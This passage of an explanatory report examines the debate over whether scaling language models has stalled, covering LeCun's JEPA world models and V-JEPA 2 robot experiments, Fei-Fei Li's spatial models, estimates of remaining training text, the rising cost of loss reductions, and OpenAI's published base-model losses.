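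Some evidence supports LeCun on the remaining charge, that of waste. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study of what video models store internally, which found that training to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes the stored features useful for choosing actions. The survey counts this in favour of latent prediction, though a model can also predict the future in pixels. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which latent prediction was more robust than prediction of the raw input when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard. According to the paper's theory, a smaller representation takes less data to learn but limits what the model can express.

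### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

The fourth argument concerns planning. In April, at Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Anyone with such a model can plan by choosing a goal, imagining sequences of actions, and carrying out the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. People do this in new situations. According to LeCun, developers have to train a language model for every situation it may encounter, and a model that seemed brilliant a moment earlier can give a nonsensical answer to a question outside its training.

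He says a pure language model does no search and just produces the next token. He concedes that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but considers this a very primitive form of search. He also thinks these systems should search among abstract ideas, as people do, rather than among strings of words.

This is a good argument against a model that has only read what other people wrote, but a weaker one against a model that acts. When a coding agent runs a command and reads the output, the transcript records a state, an action and the next state. A next-token predictor that trains on many such transcripts has to learn what commands do. Reinforcement learning then rewards the actions that worked. A robot's movements could serve as tokens in the same way, but recordings of them are scarce, and hardly any video on the web comes with the motor commands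 that produced the movements it shows.

LeCun's answer to that shortage is to learn most of the world model by watching and only the last part by acting.

### How a JEPA learns

His design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a world model without generation: a JEPA never produces a picture of what comes next. The video version that Assran and colleagues trained at Meta works like this:

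1. The training program cuts a clip into blocks, each two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these embeddings together with markers that give the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a guess at the embedding of each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the full clip and supplies the embeddings that the predictor should have produced.
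5. The loss is the average absolute difference between guess and target on the hidden blocks. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimises

| P(m, E(x)) − E′(y) |

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y the full clip, m the position markers, E the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the target encoder.

Suppose the clip shows a car passing a tree. The exact arrangement of leaves in a hidden block is unpredictable, so recording it increases the encoder's loss. Recording the car's position does not, because the position is predictable. Training therefore pushes the encoder to discard the arrangement of the leaves and keep the position of the car.

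The weakness lies in step 4. In next-token prediction the right answer comes from text the model can't change, but in a JEPA it comes from a network that is itself learning. If the encoder turns every clip into the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the representation contains no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to it.

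Assran and colleagues prevent collapse by making the target encoder a slow-moving average of the encoder's recent parameters. Training also never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the loss, so the two networks can't quickly converge on giving every clip the same embedding. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method, which adds a penalty unless the embeddings spread out in all directions like a multidimensional bell curve. Identical embeddings would incur a heavy penalty. *LeWorldModel* presents a JEPA with 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on much larger pretrained networks, with competitive results on simulated control tasks.

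### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is the largest published test of the idea among these systems, and the one that was used on real robots. Assran and colleagues trained its encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, on 22 million samples made up of more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The video lasts over 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. This stage of training included no information about anyone's actions.

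The team then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The clips lasted four seconds, at four frames per second. Each frame came with seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The predictor learned to predict the next frame's embedding from the current embedding and an action. The researchers gave the predictor no information about what task the arm was performing or whether an attempt had succeeded.

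The researchers set the robot a task by giving it a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the camera image and the goal image, then samples 800 possible actions at random. The predictor predicts the embedding that each action would produce, and the program measures its distance from the goal image's embedding. It samples a new batch around the best candidates, repeats this for ten rounds and carries out the best action, which can move the gripper by up to about 13 centimetres. It then takes a new image and plans again, so prediction errors have little time to build up.

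The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations and outputs actions directly. In the second laboratory, they also compared it with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to predict the effects of actions. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

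| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

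Getting this result from 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, in rooms the model had never seen, is impressive. The numbers are rough, however, because each comes from only 20 trials. Samples that small can easily produce oddities. For example, the model placed the cup more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test, although placing requires grasping. The researchers also helped a good deal. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied intermediate photographs of the gripper holding the object and of the object near its destination, and the program switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

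The comparison with Cosmos is relevant to LeCun's third argument because Cosmos is a generative model. It was trained on 20 million hours of video, far more than V-JEPA 2. But planning a single action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidate actions per round. V-JEPA 2-AC was therefore about 150 times faster per predicted outcome, which is a strong practical argument for not predicting pixels. It is less clear that Cosmos's model of the scene was any worse, because Cosmos was tested with far fewer candidates and, as far as the team knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

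These experiments also reduce the disagreement between LeCun and his opponents. V-JEPA 2's encoder and V-JEPA 2-AC are both Transformers, and V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the next frame's embedding from earlier frames and actions, much as a language model predicts the next token. Scaling also helps the encoder. Training on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, using a billion parameters instead of 300 million added another 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. "A different architecture" therefore means, for the most part, a different training objective and a planning loop around the network. Someone who believes in scaling could adopt both and keep almost everything else, though LeCun would still be right that predicting text or pixels was the wrong goal.

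### What AMI Labs has released

AMI Labs launched in March 2026 with $1.03 billion in funding. In July it said it would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial use in 2027. By late November it had no product, public interface for developers or official model, according to FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026). It has published only research papers and code.

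The most substantial of the papers is *H-JEPA*, from October, by Zhang and colleagues at AMI Labs and several universities. It addresses the two obstacles to long plans that Assran and colleagues had reported. Errors accumulate with every predicted step, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options per step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below and uses a more abstract representation. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and each point on the route becomes a subgoal for the level below. This repeats down to the lowest level, which outputs movements.

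In a simulation where a four-legged "ant" must get through a maze, a single-level model succeeded 18% of the time and a three-level model 73%, with less computation for planning. The higher levels had learned to discard the position of the legs and keep the position of the ant. Part of the gain came from these separate representations, since a hierarchy that used the same representation at every level did only about half as well. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%. The three-level model did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

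Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the principle of keeping whatever is predictable. When they trained on real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects changed from one recording to the next, the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot, because the background stays the same throughout a recording and is by far the easiest thing to predict. A model that predicts pixels can't leave out the arm, although it also spends computation on irrelevant details such as leaves. Plans made with the encoder's model scored zero, no better than leaving the arm still. Prediction alone had not found the right abstraction, so the researchers had to specify what mattered by adding a loss term that trains the model to infer, from two successive states, which action led from one to the other.

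With the extra term, the two-level model produced plans closer to the human operator's movements than the single-level model did. The team scored these plans against recordings and has not yet tested them on a physical robot.

AMI Labs takes a milder position on language models than its founder, Yann LeCun. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models a complement to language models rather than a replacement, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. The forecast's author, who admits to believing in language models, gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028, most likely in an area such as video planning or physical reasoning.

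### Fei-Fei Li and spatial models

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, agrees with LeCun that text is not enough but draws a different conclusion. Her company, World Labs, builds models of three-dimensional space. In the World Labs essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026), she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how objects respond to force.

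The essay starts from the difference between the state of the world and an observation of it. The state is everything that is the case at a given moment, including the position, speed and properties of every object. An observation is the partial view that reaches a camera or an eye. Li sorts world models by what they output:

- Renderers output observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Most video generators belong here. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above and fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.
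- Simulators output the state itself, with geometry and physics that hold up when an architect measures them or a robot trains in them.
- Planners output actions.

Li considers simulators the most important, because a program that has the state of the world can derive from it both the picture and the consequences of an action. About planners, she writes that almost all the impressive robot videos of the past two years come from tightly controlled laboratory setups with few objects and short tasks.

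Li's criticism of renderers resembles LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction, but their remedies differ. LeCun wants a model to discard the details it can't predict, while Li wants it to produce more detail, in the form of explicit shapes, materials and dynamics that other software can use. LeCun's approach suits a robot that has to decide quickly where to put its hand, but is little use to an engineer who needs to know whether the hand will fit through a gap.

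Li doesn't reject generation or scaling either. In September World Labs presented a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data together. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an autoregressive diffusion Transformer, so it generates output in the way LeCun advises against. The model improves with more training compute, and the company expects this to continue. Later that month World Labs announced that it was joining the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, *Research & Insights*).

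Other researchers who have turned to world models also stress what text leaves out. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, a task that involves the scene's geometry, the hand's movement and its contact with the cup (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). This is an argument for using other data and outputs, but it doesn't show that a Transformer couldn't learn from them.

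Li thinks the difficulty is getting suitable data. Three-dimensional recordings with explicit geometry, material properties and physical annotations are orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and robot demonstrations are also scarce. Simulators can generate more data, but their scenes sometimes contain objects of the wrong size or surfaces that pass through each other, and a robot trained in those scenes learns incorrect physics.

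## The case that data and money are running out

Many researchers accept that scaling has worked but expect it to slow, because developers are running short of new text and each improvement costs far more than the last. They can accept the scaling law as it stands and doubt only that anyone can afford to keep scaling. But they disagree about what is going wrong and what should come next.

### Who holds this view

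Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since March 2022 that deep learning is "hitting a wall". He wrote then that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is far from comprehension, and that they are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips. Much of the field ridiculed him, including LeCun, who now has his own doubts about language models. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) concluded that pure scaling had failed. His main complaint is that the models are unreliable. Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, yet its answers to him included an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

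Examples like these show that a model makes mistakes, but without an error rate they can't show whether it makes fewer than its predecessor. One of Marcus's more specific warnings has not held up. In an earlier post, he cited a manuscript on BIG-bench, then a leading collection of test tasks. The manuscript estimated that mastering BIG-bench by scaling would take just over a quarter of all the electricity the United States used in 2022, or roughly 115 gigawatts running all year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By then Google DeepMind had published a harder replacement, because leading models were nearly perfect on many of BIG-bench's difficult tasks.

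Marcus also expected that letting models reason for longer would help in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not in the open-ended real world. A computer can partly check physical predictions by comparing them with recordings of what happened, but there is no similar set of correct answers for judging what matters in a cluttered scene.

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling between two ages of research. Companies liked pretraining because it was a safe investment: adding data and compute to a known recipe reliably gave a better model. But the data are finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he expects a new way of learning to fix this, perhaps in 5 to 20 years. He has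 an interest in this view, because his company has much less money than OpenAI or Google and would benefit if ideas mattered more than budgets.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research lab, asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found a systematic trend of smaller models beating larger ones. Hooker credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as training on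 instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, though. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon had 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, even though it is 22 times smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains why developers moved to smaller models. Once running a model costs at least as much as training it, a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper overall. Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns to match the performance of a large one, but someone has to build the large model first.

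Better algorithms are not always an alternative to scale either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in big ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token) saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Hooker has since founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining. Fortune (2026) calls it a significant bet against the industry's prevailing wisdom.

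She also sat on the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. Its November 2026 report credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that the approach "is running into data and compute constraints" (Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the main findings). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the 12 panellists expect further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. They do not predict stagnation, and they expect the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

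In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The wording is ambiguous, because a respondent who expected reinforcement learning to supply the missing part could have counted it as either a current approach or a new one. Reasoning models were also only about six months old when the panel published its results in March 2025, and AGI is a broader target than human-like perception and prediction.

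### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the standard estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They put the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts only text good enough to train on and allows for several passes through it, so the number of different tokens is smaller. They projected that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2026, Stanford HAI still gives the same window, but notes that the dates depend on the assumptions.

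Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A developer that uses 30 trillion today and doubles or triples its dataset every year will use up a stock of 300 trillion in two to three and a half years. A stock of 1,000 trillion would last only one or two years longer, so even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date when the data runs out very little.

Running out would not make models worse, since the old text remains available. It would stop one term of the scaling law from shrinking. On Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the loss from finite data is

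410.7 / (30 trillion)^0.28 = 0.069 nats per token

at 30 trillion tokens, and 0.036 at 300 trillion. All the remaining text would therefore lower the loss by 0.033 nats. The 2024 re-estimate of the constants makes both penalties less than half as large. Seen this way, the shortage looks mild, because developers have already had most of the benefit that more text of the same kind can bring. It is more serious for anyone who hoped that a large further improvement would come from text, and for subjects on which people have written little, where the average says nothing about how much a model still has to learn.

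The supply of text is also getting harder to use. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI has written more than half of new online articles since January 2025. Some AI developers now pay for private material. In May 2025, for example, Amazon licensed text from *The New York Times*.

### Reading the same text again

A developer with too little text can train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

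D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much different text, so repeated text is almost as good as new text at this stage. Sixteen passes are only as useful as 10.6 times as much text, and more passes can never raise that figure above 16.4. As the model nears that limit, it has learned nearly everything it can from the text and starts to memorise passages, which doesn't help it predict new ones.

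Newer results suggest that this ceiling depends on the training recipe. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law with a separate penalty for memorisation, which grows with the number of passes over the data and with the size of the model relative to its data. To counteract this penalty, they use much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter toward zero during training, and they combine several trained networks in an ensemble. With both methods, the loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling as compute grows, while under earlier recipes it rises.

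At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 5 trillion tokens would call for a model of 250 billion parameters. For 10^29 operations, about 170,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, the new law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters in total across the ensemble. This figure is extrapolated from much smaller runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a survey of the literature that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable.

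Vegesna and colleagues chose this direction with human learning in mind. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from perhaps 200 million words. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain has 500,000 parameters for every token, while Chinchilla had one for every 20 tokens. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much of the brain's wiring comes from evolution rather than learning. But if the approach works at larger scale, developers who run short of text could make up for it by buying more compute.

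### Text written by models

Developers can also have one model write training text for the next. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that such synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Models can deteriorate badly when synthetic text replaces real text. Keeping the real text alongside the synthetic text prevents this, but adding more synthetic text doesn't necessarily improve the model. Training on a mixture of the two can be five to ten times faster, though the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Training purely on synthetic text has worked for small models and narrow tasks.

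This pattern makes sense because a model can't add facts it never learned. When it writes about cups and tables, it can rearrange what it has learned, explain it more clearly or give more examples, which can help a model trained on that text learn faster. New information about cups has to come from outside, for instance from a simulator that calculates where a cup falls. For code and mathematics, it can come from a program that runs the code or a proof checker. This may be why synthetic data do better in the later stages of training, where developers can often check an answer before they train on it. Stanford HAI reports gains there in reasoning, reinforcement learning and the use of long contexts.

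Careful selection of real text also helps. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, filtered for quality and changed the data mixture between training stages. Stanford HAI says the 32-billion-parameter model is comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. That description is generous, at least in mathematics, because Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 high-school competition and Grok 4 scored 92.7% in Stanford HAI's own chart. The smaller model therefore got about three times as many answers wrong, though its score is still remarkable for its size.

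### Video and sensor data

Counted in tokens, video is far more plentiful than text. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. Suppose a developer keeps one frame per second and cuts each frame into 256 patches, as Shukor and colleagues did with their images. Then

260 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 256 patches ≈ 240 trillion tokens

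so one year of uploads to one website comes close to the whole effective stock of text. At 24 frames per second it would be almost 6,000 trillion.

Neighbouring patches and frames are so alike that these tokens contain much less new information than words do, and nobody knows how many of them equal one word. Many of the videos also show someone talking to a camera. Still, by this count the 20 million hours of video behind Nvidia's Cosmos come to only about 18 trillion tokens, so video is far from exhausted. The cost of computing, and perhaps copyright, will limit developers long before they run out of recordings.

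Recordings of action, unlike video, are scarce. The roughly 62 hours of robot video behind V-JEPA 2-AC come with only about 6 million numbers describing the gripper, fewer than the words in a hundred long novels. Every additional hour costs money, because someone has to operate the robots or build a simulator. The argument that data is running out is therefore weakest for perception, which can draw on video, and strongest for predicting the results of one's own movements.

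### Why each step costs more

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a puzzle in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Scaling has clearly worked, and GPT-3's text was visibly better than GPT-2's, but the returns look terrible when measured by loss, the measure used in the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

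The later formula, with its floor E, gives a less extreme answer, because only the excess over the floor can shrink. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, *Small-Scale Experiments* gives the result as a power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

C is compute, and a and b are the exponents for parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues' values of 0.34 and 0.28 give an exponent of −0.154, so halving the excess takes about 90 times as much compute. With the re-estimated exponents, it takes about 47 times as much.

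Suppose a company wants each new model to lower the loss by a fixed amount, say 0.05 nats, starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. The last column is based on the illustrative assumptions that the first model cost $10 million and that prices and methods never change.

| Loss | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Multiple of the previous step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 1 | – | $10 million |
| 1.89 | 4.3 | 4.3 | $43 million |
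| 1.84 | 28 | 6.5 | $280 million |
| 1.79 | 390 | 14 | $3.9 billion |
| 1.74 | 36,000 | 91 | $360 billion |

Each equal improvement takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, because the loss is getting closer to its floor. The final 0.05 nats would take infinite compute. Inference compute must also be multiplied to get steady gains. Ord reproduces OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises smoothly with thinking time, but only because each equal distance along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute.

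Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that building ever-larger models is unsustainable because the demand for compute grows faster than performance. MIT researchers simulated one developer that multiplies its computing budget by 3.6 every year and another that spends $1,000. According to MIT Sloan, the first developer's lead peaks after about five years and then steadily narrows. Jayson Lynch, one of the researchers, attributes this to the "strongly diminishing returns" in the laws that predict performance. But under any law with a minimum error, two improving models eventually converge, so the simulation is informative only to the extent that distance from that minimum measures what customers care about.

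The world's supply of AI chips has been growing fast enough to allow some of these steps. Stanford HAI estimates that total capacity has risen 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a company's training compute grew at that rate, it would increase 90-fold in just under four years, enough to halve the company's excess loss once.

Electricity supply will make that growth hard to sustain. A hundred times today's capacity would draw about 3,000 gigawatts with current chips, not far below the world's average electricity output. Leading chips have become about ten times more efficient over the past decade, and another tenfold improvement would cut that to 300 gigawatts, or ten times New York state's peak demand. Developers could put a larger share of their chips into a single training run, but that would be a one-time gain. Local opposition is also growing. Constantin reports that American voters rejected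 data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### Why prices fall all the same

Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This 750-fold drop was much faster than the average.

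This is compatible with Ord's paradox because the power law gives the cost of reaching a better score with methods and prices fixed, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching the same score as chips, algorithms and competition change. If a better score costs 100 times as much as the present one, and the cost of every score falls by a factor of 13 each year, then in about 1.8 years the better score will cost what the present one costs today (13^1.8 is roughly 100). A customer with a constant budget would then see steady progress, even though the next step always looked very expensive.

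The calculation is more favourable to customers than to developers. Epoch AI's figure is for running existing models, and much of the saving comes from small models that imitate large ones. Someone must first pay to train a model that reaches the score. Training does get cheaper as methods improve. If efficiency rose, say, threefold a year, then combined with the 3.3-fold growth in chips, a developer's effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and a hundredfold step would take two years instead of four. But methods can't be relied on to improve at a constant rate, and Hooker, Sutskever and the optimists disagree about whether they will keep doing so.

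The fall in prices also gives developers little time to earn back what they spend. A company that pays for an expensive improvement can charge a premium until its rivals catch up, but after a year the same performance may sell for a thirteenth of the price. Marcus predicted in 2025 that such price wars, combined with unreliable models, would keep many AI companies from ever recovering their investments. The AI100 panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Stanford HAI, however, finds that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, and estimates that American consumers get $172 billion of value a year from generative AI, up 54% in a year. Most of them pay little or nothing for it, so developers collect little of that value and can't use it to fund the next training run until they find a way to charge for it.

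## Has pretraining stalled? The record of training loss

If pretraining had stopped working, the loss of new models would have stopped falling. Leading AI companies rarely publish these losses, so for most of the past three years outsiders based their arguments on leaks and on how new models felt to use. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

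### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

Talk of a stall became widespread in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at programming. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. These reports relied on unnamed insiders and contained no loss figures. In December, Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

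OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. He found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. It scored 36.7% on a high-school mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, scored 87.3%. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer interface within five months.

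GPT-4.5's small improvement over GPT-4 is what the scaling law predicts from a tenfold increase in compute, though many people took it as a sign that pretraining had stalled. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the excess loss. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, by outside estimates, which removes nearly half. GPT-4.5 therefore felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4, as the scaling law would lead us to expect.

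OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that a dollar spent on reinforcement learning then improved ability more than a dollar spent on pretraining, and that OpenAI was in a hurry. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many long attempts at each problem, and the compute needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with a tenth of the parameters can therefore make about ten times as many attempts with the same compute, so it made sense to do intensive reinforcement learning on a smaller base model instead of the largest one. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because further increases in reinforcement learning would soon become expensive. On this account, the fall in compute reflects OpenAI's priorities in 2025 and is only weak evidence about whether pretraining still worked.

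### The losses of OpenAI's models

The figures Pachocki published on 22 November are the losses of 13 base models, so they leave out whatever reinforcement learning added later. Every model predicted the same held-out files from OpenAI's own codebase. Private code makes a good test because it isn't on the web, where a model might have been trained on it. OpenAI had described the same kind of test in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It fitted a scaling law to small training runs, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code. The prediction was accurate, so loss on internal code followed the law at least up to GPT-4's compute.

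Code is much more predictable than prose. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 nats per token. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, while Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 on general text corresponds to a perplexity of 7.

Within the series, the models fall into a clear pattern, which Mowshowitz describes:

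| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Start of a nearly flat stretch |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | An exception, well below its neighbours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Little different from GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.3 (early 2026) | Start of the decline |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | About level with GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Far below GPT-5.2 |
| Unreleased internal model | Lower still |

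Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the break and by 0.156 nats a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fitted line drops by about 0.07 nats in the three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. At the recent rate, a developer would cross Pachocki's whole window in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

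The factor of seven is imprecise because, with so few points, the slopes depend on where the fit puts the break and how much an outlier such as GPT-4.5 pulls the line. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit; even a factor of four is a large change.

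It is also the opposite of what steady scaling would produce. If a developer's effective compute (its compute multiplied by its efficiency gains) grows by the same factor every year, its excess loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing 1.4-fold a year, it would have to grow about tenfold a year, because 1.4^7 is 10.5.

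Tenfold growth a year is plausible, since the growth in AI chips and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would together give about that much. By that standard, 2026 looks like a normal year for a company with OpenAI's resources, and the three years before it look unusually slow. But the result is sensitive to the assumed starting rate of 1.4. A starting rate of 1.6 would require 27-fold growth.

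Part of the flat stretch in loss reflects which models OpenAI chose to build. By early 2025, OpenAI had reached a loss with GPT-4.5 that its ordinary models did not match until GPT-5.5, about a year later. It did so by building a bigger model, as the scaling law predicts, and then went back to smaller ones that were cheaper to run and to train with reinforcement learning. A plot of the best loss OpenAI had achieved by each date would show a step down in February 2025, a pause of about a year, and then the decline of 2026.

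Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. That plot would show whether GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5 with less compute, and whether the losses of 2026 came from larger runs or better methods.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

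The most concrete worry is that the tokenizer changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary can encode the same file in fewer tokens, which raises the average surprise per token. Suppose a file contains 800 nats of surprise for a given model. The loss is 0.80 if the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.84 if it is split into 950, although the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, a shift of 0.04 could have hidden a good deal of real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, since the fitted decline over three years was 0.07.

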